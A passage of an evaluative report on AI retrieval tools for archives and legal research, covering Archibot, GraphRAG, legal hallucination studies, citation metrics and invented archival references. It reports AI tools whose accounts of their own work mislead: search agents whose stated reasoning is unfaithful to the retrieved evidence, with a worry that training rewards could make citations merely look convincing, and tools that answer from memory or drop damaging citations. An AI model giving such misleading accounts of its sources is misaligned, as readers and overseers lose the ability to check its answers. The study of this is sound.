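TRACE was compared mostly with single searches. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave multi-step search a harder test. They used 46,709 Ming and Qing government documents and 120 questions, each with one reference document. Their fixed system rewords the question several ways, merges keyword and embedding results, re-sorts them and gives the model 15 passages. In the multi-step system, the model writes its own queries for the same search engine, gets five passages at a time and decides when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers in both systems.

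A model judge gave the multi-step search answers an average of 4.21 out of 5 and the fixed search answers 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance. The same answering model scored 2.31 without any documents. Multi-step search did better on 41 questions, fixed search did better on 44, and they tied on 35. This agrees with the French results, where TRACE also gained very little on questions that needed one document.

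(Scores from model judges need some caution. When Pellet and colleagues gave a judge the source documents, it approved all 20 answers that a historian had marked correct, but also 16 of the 30 that the historian had not.)

The extra searches helped most when the first one failed. On 18 questions, only a later search found the reference document, and the multi-step answers to these questions scored 0.54 points higher on average. One question concerned an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The software had split the relevant document into two passages. The fixed system kept only one passage per document, in this case the one without the edict, and answered that no such record existed. The multi-step system retrieved the same passage on its third search, put the date back into its query and found the edict on the fourth. TRACE rejects passages rather than whole documents, which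 guards against this kind of loss.

Another question asked how much customs revenue officials had actually transferred to Fujian. The fixed system found the correct answer, 340,000 taels of silver after two deductions. The multi-step system changed its query from the final total to the total amount allocated, which led it to a later, separate transfer. It added three transfers together and answered 1,100,000 taels. All three figures were in the documents, so a historian who checked each one would have found it correct, and would have caught the mistake only by noticing that the figures did not belong in the same sum.

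## The European Parliament's archive assistant and questions about a whole collection

The French and Taiwanese test questions were each based on one document or a few. Readers of a public archive may also ask about the whole collection, such as how often a parliament debated a war, or whether it ever did. Since October 2024, anyone has been able to put such questions to the European Parliament's historical archives through an assistant called "Ask the EP Archives", or Archibot. Euronews (2024) reported at the launch that it uses Anthropic's model Claude. Luxembourg's national library has a similar assistant, and the US National Archives have piloted one called Archie AI.

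### What Archibot searches and returns

The Parliament's archives hold about five million items. According to the European Parliament's *2024 Jahresbericht*, its annual report, a public web dashboard gives access to more than 3.2 million documents from 1952 to 2004. Archibot is one tab on that dashboard and takes questions about 1952 to 1994. (An older chatbot on the Parliament's intranet has the same name.)

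It is unclear how many of these documents Archibot searches. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* gives a figure of 2.1 million. C2DH's *Revolutionizing Historical Research*, which announces a talk by two people from the Parliament, mentions only "thousands of legislative documents". Coverage of the launch gave 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. The large figures may describe the dashboard, and the small ones what the assistant could search at the time. If 75,000 is still right, a user who relies on Anthropic's figure is searching less than 4% of the documents they think they are.

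*Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025), written by the head of the archives unit, explains how the search works. The software cuts documents into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens. A keyword search based on the names in the question fetches the ten best results, and an embedding search fetches another 20. A second model re-sorts these 30, and the software keeps at most eight, which contain about 1,800 words in total. The published limit used to be ten documents. The software also drops any result that scores 40% of the top score or less. Claude then writes an answer with references.

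Users can ask questions in any of the EU's 24 official languages, whatever language the documents are in. The Parliament sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

Delépine writes that retrieval avoids hallucination, but retrieval systems can still produce unsupported claims. Anthropic claims that Archibot cuts the time needed to find and analyse documents by 80%, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

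### Which questions a few documents can settle

The Parliament tested a prototype with questions in French, sometimes giving the model retrieved documents and sometimes not. The results in European Parliament (2025) come from Titan, an Amazon model, so they can't give an error rate for Claude, but they still help show which questions suit this design.

When given documents, Titan correctly listed the six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community. Without them, it misinterpreted CECA, the community's French abbreviation, as a southern African trade bloc. Even with documents, it answered that the main aim of the Treaty of Paris was to create a community of Eastern European countries. Adding "in 1951" to the question produced an answer about coal and steel under one of the two prompts tested. History Lab (2025), which runs a similar assistant for government documents, advises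 users to include dates and names and to split up complicated questions.

The prototype also answered a question about whether the Parliament had discussed the Iran–Iraq conflict. The answer was yes under both prompts, but the dates differed. A single record of a debate is enough to justify answering yes.

The assistant did much worse when asked which documents the Parliament had on the conflict. Two tests with the same instruction at temperature zero produced lists of eight and nine items. The second list included two written questions about energy supplies that were missing from the first. The lists also differed on who had tabled motion PE 84.124. A reader with only one of the lists could not have told what was missing.

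The following questions about the same conflict need very different amounts of evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed | Can eight documents settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Parliament discuss the war? | One record of a discussion | Yes, if the answer is yes |
| What did a particular motion ask for? | That motion | Yes |
| How many motions did members table? | Every motion | No |
| Did concern shift from oil to refugees? | A fair selection from each period | No |
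| Did members never mention chemical weapons? | Every relevant record | Only by finding a mention |

Some questions that look like simple lookups belong in the lower half of this table. The answer to "When did the Parliament first debate the war?" is a single date, but the earliest debate among eight documents may not be the earliest in the archive. Words such as "first", "only", "most" and "usually" are a good warning sign. One passage can supply the answer if somebody has already researched the question. For example, a committee report from 1988 might give the number of motions, but the reader then depends on the committee's count.

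Providers encourage broad questions too. Luxembourg's library suggests asking for a summary of what happened on 1 January 1944. An internal demonstration at the US National Archives included the question of how President Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War. Answering that requires an argument about causes, however many records are available.

### Why better search doesn't help with counting

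Suppose that $R$ documents in the archive bear on a question and the model reads $k$ of them. Even if every document it reads is relevant,

$$\text{recall}\le\frac{k}{R}$$

If 400 documents are relevant and the model reads ten, recall is at most 2.5%. With Archibot's current limit of eight, it is at most 2%. Even a perfect search engine couldn't exceed these limits, and reading all 30 candidates would raise the maximum only to 7.5%. The model also can't estimate how many relevant documents there are, because eight relevant passages look the same in the prompt whether the archive holds 40 more or 4,000.

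Comparing periods is no safer. Suppose six of the eight documents date from the first half of the war and two from the second. Even if the archive had equal numbers from both halves and the software picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Search software also doesn't pick at random, as the absence of the 1950s from the *Spiegel* results showed.

The hardest thing to establish is that the archive has nothing on a subject. If none of the eight documents mentions chemical weapons, either no document in the archive does or the search missed the ones that do. Even TRACE failed to put the right document in its top ten for about one in nine of the questions that needed only one document.

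The limit of eight is a design choice, however, and current models can read far more. Four hundred passages of 300 tokens come to 120,000 tokens, which would cost 24 cents as input to GPT-6.2 Sol. But nobody knows in advance that the number is 400, and a model that reads all the passages at once may still miscount them.

A better method for counting is to fetch far too many candidates, have a model label each one separately as relevant or not, and let ordinary software add up the labels. With 2,000 candidate passages, the reading would cost about $1.20 at Sol's prices, plus the instructions and output. The labels will contain errors, but these can be corrected for. If the model accepts a share $s$ of the relevant passages and a share $f$ of the irrelevant ones, and accepts $c$ of the $N$ candidates in total, then the estimated number of relevant passages is

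$$\hat R=\frac{c-fN}{s-f}$$

Suppose the model accepts 440 of the 2,000 candidates, and a historian who checks a few hundred labels by hand finds that $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.05. The estimated number of relevant passages is then (440 − 100)/0.85 = 400. This estimate leaves out any relevant passage that never became a candidate. Several passages may also come from one document, so the software has to group them by document before it counts documents.

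If an archive has structured records, a database query can count them. Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches*, built a prototype search tool for German auction records in the Getty Provenance Index, which researchers use to trace looted art. To test it, they wrote database queries that defined the expected results. One selected works by Picasso or Matisse, sold at the Fischer auction house in 1939, whose descriptions contained the German word for family, child or woman. A query like this returns every matching record and can count them exactly, but it misses a painting described as "Mutter" (mother).

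The prototype fetches the 100 closest records and gives researchers a shortlist to check instead of a finished answer. Archibot could do the same for questions that begin "which documents", since a list of 100 titles would be much more helpful than a paragraph about eight documents.

### GraphRAG

In *From Local to Global* (2024), Edge, Trinh and colleagues at Microsoft proposed GraphRAG, a method for answering broad questions. A model reads the whole collection in advance. From each passage, it extracts entities such as people, places and organisations, along with the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each. The software then merges entries with the same name to form a network.

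Next, an algorithm called Leiden divides the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common measure of how good a division is, called modularity, is

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of links in the network, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to members of the group. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. In the harbour minutes, suppose Mr Pascoe, the strike committee and the Ship Inn are all linked to one another, as are the harbour master, the dredger and its contractor. One more link joins Pascoe to the harbour master, making seven. Treating these as two groups gives 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36, while putting all six names in one group gives 0. The algorithm therefore separates the strike from the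 dredging.

It then divides large groups into smaller ones, and the model writes a summary of every group at each level. To answer a question, the software gives the model all the summaries from one level in batches, so every part of the collection has a chance to contribute. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers rated 0 and puts the highest-rated ones into a final prompt, from which the model writes the full answer.

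Edge and colleagues used two test collections, about a million tokens of podcast transcripts on technology and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. A model invented typical users for each collection and wrote 125 broad questions that they might ask. Another model then compared pairs of answers without any reference answer. These are the percentages of comparisons in which methods that covered the whole collection beat plain retrieval:

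| Criterion | Podcasts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 72–83 | 72–80 |
| Diversity of perspectives | 75–82 | 62–71 |

Plain retrieval gave the more direct answers. The ranges also include a method without a network, in which the model read all the source text in batches and combined the partial answers. Against that method, GraphRAG's better versions won only 57% of the comprehensiveness comparisons on the podcasts and 64% on the news, so most of the improvement came from covering the whole collection. The network's main benefit was that its top-level summaries needed over 97% fewer tokens per question than the source text.

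The judging is the weakest part of the test. A model that prefers the more comprehensive of two answers may be rewarding the one that makes more statements, and nobody measured how many were true. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), Han, Shomer and colleagues found that a judge's preference could reverse when they swapped the order of the two answers. Plain retrieval did well on questions about single facts, while graph methods helped more with questions that combined several. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Zeng, Yan and colleagues corrected for biases in the questions and the judging and found much smaller gains than earlier work had reported. In the 2026 tests on scanned French documents, two other graph systems barely improved on embedding search, though those questions weren't about the whole collection.

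GraphRAG is therefore a reasonable way to get an overview of an unfamiliar collection, but not to count items in it. A group summary might mention "several motions on the war", and phrases like that can't be added up to give a total. GraphRAG also can't show that a collection never mentions a subject, because a single passing mention can easily drop out of the summaries.

GraphRAG also makes an answer harder to check. In plain retrieval, the model rewrites the source once. In GraphRAG, a statement may be rewritten five times: in a description of the entity, a merged description, a group summary, a partial answer and the final answer. If each rewriting preserves a statement's meaning 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 77% of statements keep their meaning through all five.

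Suppose a page of the minutes records that Mr Pascoe denied meeting the committee at the Ship Inn. The software might extract the relationship that Pascoe "is associated with" the inn, and the group summary might then describe the inn as a meeting place for Pascoe and the committee. The software can record which passages went into each summary, but a summary of a large group may draw on hundreds of them. The historian would have to find the one that mentions the inn to learn that Pascoe had denied the meeting.

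### Finding documents and writing history

The home page of the European Parliament's archives invites people to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". A historian and a philosopher of science have objected to this kind of language. They accept that natural-language search helps people find documents, especially those that share a theme but no keyword, but they object that "ask the archives" presents finding documents and writing history as one task. A historian selects sources by stated criteria, asks who produced them and why, and compares them with other accounts, while an assistant answers from a handful of documents without taking these steps.

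The language also hides how the documents were selected. Officials decided what to record, archivists decided what to keep, and someone decided what to scan first. Archibot can draw only on what remains after those decisions. When staff checked records from the Parliament's second and third terms, 3% had irregularities that needed correcting. According to the European Parliament, the problems found in such checks included contradictory dates, missing digital copies and unreadable documents.

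Two people may also get different answers to the same question. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this when the wording is identical, but the assistant may still retrieve different passages if the wording changes slightly. A reader who sees only one confidently worded answer won't know that someone else got a different one.

One reply is that these misunderstandings are not new. People trusted bad history books long before chatbots, and many readers never thought about how archivists chose what to keep. Catalogues and keyword searches also steer researchers towards some records. The critics agree but say the assistants make things worse. In the past, people who ignored the role of expertise were still usually relying on an expert's work. Now they may be relying on a system that makes more mistakes and whose choices are harder to examine, and because the conversation is easy, they are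 less likely to notice the missing steps.

This answer is plausible but lacks evidence about what users do. The critics quote enthusiastic LinkedIn comments, including one from a reader pleased that history was at last available without filters or opinions. A few comments show that the misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is or whether the assistant caused it. The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair, because most of Archibot's users would never have consulted a historian.

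According to EIPA's *Unlocking European Parliament cultural heritage archives*, the project's aims include helping historians and students and making younger citizens more aware of the Parliament's role. A student who reads only Maltese, for example, can now learn roughly what a French document from 1965 contains. In 2024, the archives handled 227 requests for documents and received four study visitors, while the public dashboard recorded 14,996 sessions. Those sessions include every use of the dashboard, and Archibot was added only late in the year, but the reading room could not have reached so many people.

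Chile's Chamber of Deputies modelled ArchileBot on Archibot. Carmona Aguirre and Sanchez Rivera (2025), who describe ArchileBot in *From Valparaíso to Latin America*, stress that legal and legislative experts need to validate its answers.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the European Parliament skipped this sort of preparation. According to its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), the Parliament tested its models on 30 questions in French and did not assess the assistant for use by the general public. The Parliament's own documents described the expected users as researchers, archivists and historians.

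That criticism is stronger than the article's main example of an error, in which Claude named a first president as "Robert Schuman 7". ICCL suggests this was a café's address, but is inconsistent about whether the question concerned the Commission or the Parliament. Schuman became the first president of the Parliament's predecessor assembly in 1958, so the name may have been right and the 7 may have been a stray footnote number.

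Better labelling would address much of the objection without closing the assistant to the public. The critics suggest calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, and showing beside it how many documents the model used and how many it could have searched. For a question about the Iran–Iraq war, the label might read "Synthesis of 8 documents from 75,000 searchable files", with a link to the full list of search results.

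## Legal research tools whose citations do not support their answers

Showing readers the documents behind an answer, as Archibot's critics suggest, helps only if those documents support the answer. Researchers have measured how often they do best in law, where lawyers can check what a cited court decision held. The two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, have also marketed retrieval tools there as avoiding hallucinations.

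*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, search court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 with no documents to search.

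Of the 202 questions, 80 were general, such as practice questions for the bar exam, and 70 concerned law that varies between places or has changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't favour questions the tools got wrong.

They called an answer correct if it was relevant and contained no factual error. A correct answer was also grounded if its main claims cited legal documents that supported them and applied to the question. It was misgrounded if a cited source didn't support the claim or didn't apply, and ungrounded if the main claims had no citations. A hallucination was any answer that was incorrect or misgrounded, so the term covers plain errors and unsupported claims as well as fabrication. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. These are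 the results in per cent, with a last column that leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Tool | Correct and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | about 45 |

With 202 questions, the hallucination rates are uncertain by five to seven percentage points either way. The grading also involved judgement, and a fourth evaluator who re-marked 48 answers agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

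All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) gives GPT-4's rate as 43%. Retrieval probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would discourage it from refusing to answer. The two Thomson Reuters tools left more questions without a complete answer than GPT-4 did, and the answers they did give were not significantly more reliable.

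Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and a longer answer has more room for error. If every word carried the same risk of error, Lexis's rate would rise from 17% to $1-0.83^{350/219}$, or 26%, at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain a little over half of the gap between their rates.

### A citation to the case that ended the rule

In one of its errors, Lexis+ AI wrote that when a driver can't produce identification, or produces documents that look false, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It gave the California case *Arturo D.* as an example of a court upholding such a search without a warrant, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case that discusses *Arturo D.*, but it overturned that decision and so contradicts the answer.

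Most quick checks would miss this problem because the case exists and contains the words "Arturo D." Only someone who read *Lopez* would find it. The historian could have the same problem if the harbour board rescinded its August resolution in a September minute that quoted it. A model could easily cite the September minute as proof that the resolution was in force.

### Four causes

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by likely cause. In some cases, the search had found the wrong documents. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different legal term that sounds similar. When asked about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question depended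 on negligence.

In other cases, the tool had a suitable document and misread it. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the game *Second Life*. The cited passage only describes what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. An archive contains many passages that could be misread in this way. If the board's minutes report a letter in which the harbour master blames outside agitators, a model may present that as the board's own finding.

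The third cause was inapplicable authority, meaning a source that came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerned the wrong statute, or had since been overruled. The *Lopez* answer is one example. In another, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline by citing a case about tax court deadlines.

The rarest kind of error was agreeing with a false premise. In a trial before the main test, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court case that established a right to same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the tool answered that she dissented because of her views on international copyright. On the 22 false-premise questions in the main test, Lexis and Westlaw often corrected the mistake, and Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer.

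The next table gives the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers attributed to each cause. The columns can add up to more than 100% because an answer could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document retrieved | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Inapplicable authority | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Misreading or faulty reasoning | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6 | 0 | 3 |

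Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows how often each cause affected an answer. Poor retrieval affected about 8% of all Lexis answers and 7% of Westlaw's, and inapplicable authority affected 6% and 8%. Misreading affected 5% of Lexis's answers but 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's search was apparently about as good as Lexis's, and nearly all of its extra errors came from how the model used the documents. The breakdown is partly guesswork because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which parts the model received.

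### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then objected, fairly, in a statement to LawSites (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters later provided access to Westlaw's tool, which it called the right one for this work, and that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

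LexisNexis told the same site that its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. It also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by stressing the word "linked", which means that the company has matched the citation to a real document. A Thomson Reuters executive had also said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but in context he was talking mostly about made-up cases and statutes.

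Much of this dispute is about how to define hallucination. Magesh and colleagues point out that under the narrow definition, a tool that linked *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by a different judge. Their broader definition is more useful to anyone who has to rely on an answer, but it puts an overruled case in the same category as an invented one, even though the overruled case might still be a good starting point for research.

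A better objection is that the questions were harder than everyday ones. The researchers accept that their rates don't estimate how often the tools go wrong in ordinary use. But the rates do show that retrieval had not solved the problem, contrary to what the advertising implied.

### Evaluations since 2024

It is hard to tell how much the rates have changed, because the products are different now and the best-known later test excluded them. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August.

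Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without AI scored lower overall (69%) than any of the products (74% to 78%), partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for.

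Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinated. Each question also came with an instruction such as "Search federal case law", which made the test easier by removing one way of choosing an inapplicable authority. On the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop.

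The selection of products is the larger problem. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A company with good results would have little reason to do that, so the published scores may make the industry's products look better than they are.

The results for general chatbots form a longer series but cover only the crudest errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. The share that pointed to no real case, or to a different case from the one named, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These figures exclude real cases that didn't support the argument.

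Court records show that lawyers still get into trouble with the newer legal products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the briefs without errors.

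People still quote the figures from 2024, sometimes inaccurately. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for example, cites Magesh and colleagues for "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", but many of those responses cited real cases and misdescribed them.

### Citation precision and recall

Grading whole answers makes it hard to tell how much of an answer is wrong. Two other measures count individual claims and citations:

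$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

(This recall is different from recall at $k$, which measures the search.) Suppose a model summarises the historian's three invented passages: A on the lightning strike, B on the wage dispute and C on the union election.

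| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labourers on the quay stopped work because of lower wages. | B | Yes |
| 2. The dockers chose a new union secretary. | C | Yes |
| 3. Lightning damaged a crane. | A | Yes |
| 4. The harbour board had cut wages by a tenth. | B | No |
| 5. The strike lasted three weeks. | None | – |

Three of the five claims have support, so citation recall is 60%. Three of the four citations support their claim, so citation precision is 75%. Claim 4 is misgrounded and lowers both measures, while claim 5 is ungrounded and lowers only recall.

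Each measure is easy to improve in ways that make the summary less accurate or less useful. If the model dropped the citation from claim 4, precision would rise to 100% without improving the text. If it cited all three passages after every claim, recall would stay at 60%, but only three of the 15 citations would be useful and precision would fall to 20%. Deleting claims 4 and 5 would raise both measures to 100%, even if ten other passages described a lockout that the summary never mentions.

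The failure rate for claims is also much lower than the failure rate for answers. If every answer contained five claims that failed independently, a 17% failure rate for answers would mean that only 3.7% of claims failed, since $1-0.963^5\approx0.17$. A lawyer or historian who checked one claim per answer would usually find nothing wrong.

### Support and origin

A citation can support a claim that the model didn't get from the cited passage. For example, a model may state the usual cause of dock strikes from what it learned in training, and only then look for a passage to cite. Even if it finds a supporting passage, it can easily miss a document that contradicts the claim. Citation precision and recall can't detect this, because they only measure whether the cited passage supports the claim.

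Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations in a second pass, after writing the text, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. One answer stated an exception to a legal rule without a citation. The wording appeared in a Missouri case listed in the search results below the answer, but the state's supreme court had overruled that case on this point. If they are right, the tool removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

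ChatGPT did something similar more openly in the Vals AI test. It sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its training data anyway.

The most direct test of origin is to change the documents and see whether the answer changes, as Lewis and colleagues did when they swapped one Wikipedia index for another. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, took a less direct approach and examined the reasoning that models write between searches. Their models had learned multi-step search through reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended on the final outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each stretch of reasoning made proper use of the text the model had just retrieved. These are some of the results, in per cent, on a standard set of questions:

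| Model | Exact answer | Reasoning faithful to the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 68.5 |
| Search-R1, "Format" version | 48.8 | 24.1 |
| ReSearch | 39.6 | 70.7 |
| DeSA | 46.8 | 25.5 |

The model with the most correct answers had the least faithful reasoning. A user could not tell from the answers alone which systems used the evidence properly. But the low scores don't prove that the models answered from memory. In the "Format" version of Search-R1, the last stretch of reasoning contained the answer only 3% of the time, so the model may have used the documents without writing down how.

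Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with extra rewards for searches that followed from its reasoning, reasoning that used the search results, and final answers that followed from the reasoning. Compared with Search-R1, the model's reasoning was about 14% more faithful to the search results, and its final answers were about 7.7% more faithful to its reasoning. It also answered more questions correctly, so the gains in faithfulness did not reduce accuracy, at least in this test.

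This is promising for archives, where readers want to follow the steps from document to conclusion. But the rewards depend on how the reasoning looks to another model, so training could produce text that cites the evidence convincingly while the answer still comes from the trained model's weights. Only a test that changes the evidence would show whether the answer depends on it.

### AI answers about the news

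Legal questions are unusually technical, but a large 2025 study tested AI assistants on an everyday subject, the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

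According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with attributions that were missing, misleading or wrong to a serious degree in 31% of the answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. These categories are much broader than legal hallucination, since an entirely true answer can fail because it doesn't name its source.

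The averages also don't show how much the assistants differed. Search Engine Journal reports serious sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other three. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounted for well over half of these problems, and the other three had them in about 17% of their answers on average.

In the first round of this research, which the BBC published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. In the second round, less than a year later, the comparable figure was 37%, according to ASIS International. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the test on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. It would help if outsiders did some of the grading, because the broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers.

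### What automatic checkers catch

If checking by hand takes most of the time that the tools save, another model could do the checking instead. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were models' statements of what a case had decided, only 42 of which were accurate.

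The best system, GPT-5 with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It reliably spotted cases that didn't exist and names that didn't match the reference. It also caught 83.2% of misrepresented content and 95.2% of altered quotations, even though Liu and colleagues had changed only a word or two in each quotation. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free versions of court decisions often lack page numbers.

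False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the share of errors found, $R$, with the share of warnings that were right, $P$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $R=0.844$ and $F_1=0.55$, $P$ is about 0.41, so roughly six in ten warnings were false. A quarter of the citations in the test were bad, so if the scores count individual citations, the checker flagged about 40% of the sound ones. At that rate, in a careful document with only 5% bad citations, it would raise about nine false alarms for every real error it caught. Some of those alarms may be useful, since the system also found a few genuine mistakes in the old briefs, but a reader who gets that many false warnings will probably stop reading them.

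A checker also depends on the documents it can search. If a case is available only in a subscription database, a checker without a subscription may be unable to confirm a correct citation to it. A small archive has the same problem when a letter exists only on paper.

Some errors can't be found in the cited document. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether a source has authority for the specific claim, jurisdiction and date. Similar wording in the source and the answer can't establish this. A later court may have overruled the case, or a later minute may have corrected the earlier one, so the checker has to search for documents that the answer doesn't cite. Even when the evidence is in the cited document, it may be outside the passage the checker reads. A checker given only the paragraph of *Lopez* that describes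 *Arturo D.* could reasonably conclude that the citation supports the answer.

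## Invented archival references and silent records

The checks on legal citations all start from a document that a reader can open. Archives now also get requests for documents that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives researchers use heavily, warns in its *Important notice* of invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. Library Learning Space (2026) dates the notice to December 2025. Two of the inventions were the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

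The notice adds that a missing reference doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding information. A researcher with an exact-looking catalogue number might well suspect that it is, and the archivist has no file to produce that would disprove it.

The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT now writes an estimated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions cite publications or unique documents that don't exist. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's work with researchers, said it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A real book usually appears in many catalogues, but a real letter may be in a single box that nobody has listed. The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and it will probably limit the time staff spend on verification.

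Suppose the county record office gets 40 emailed questions a week, three of which cite invented records, and staff take 45 minutes to rule out each one. At $30 an hour, this checking costs about $3,500 a year.

Librarians were still being asked for invented references in 2026. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, said in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that before ChatGPT she could be fairly sure any citation she received existed somewhere. Invented references have also appeared in published papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Fortune (2026) reports that a separate audit of biomedical papers found at least one non-existent reference in one paper in 277 in early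 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Neither audit covered archival documents, but both bear on the ICRC's advice to find its records through published scholarship, which is still good advice if the researcher also looks the record up.

### Four results and what exposes them

A researcher who asks about the 1911 strike could get any of these:

| Result | Example | Exposed by a catalogue lookup? | Exposed by reading the document? |
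|---|---|---|---|
| A record that does not exist | A letter in a volume the archive doesn't hold | Usually | There is nothing to read |
| A real record with invented contents | A speech "quoted" from a report that contains no speech | No | Yes |
| A real record summarised beyond what it says | "Wages fell by a tenth", citing a report of "reduced wages" | No | Yes, if the reader checks each detail |
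| A gap filled with a plausible story | Talks held in a fortnight for which no minutes survive | Only if the catalogue notes the gap | Only if another document contradicts the story |

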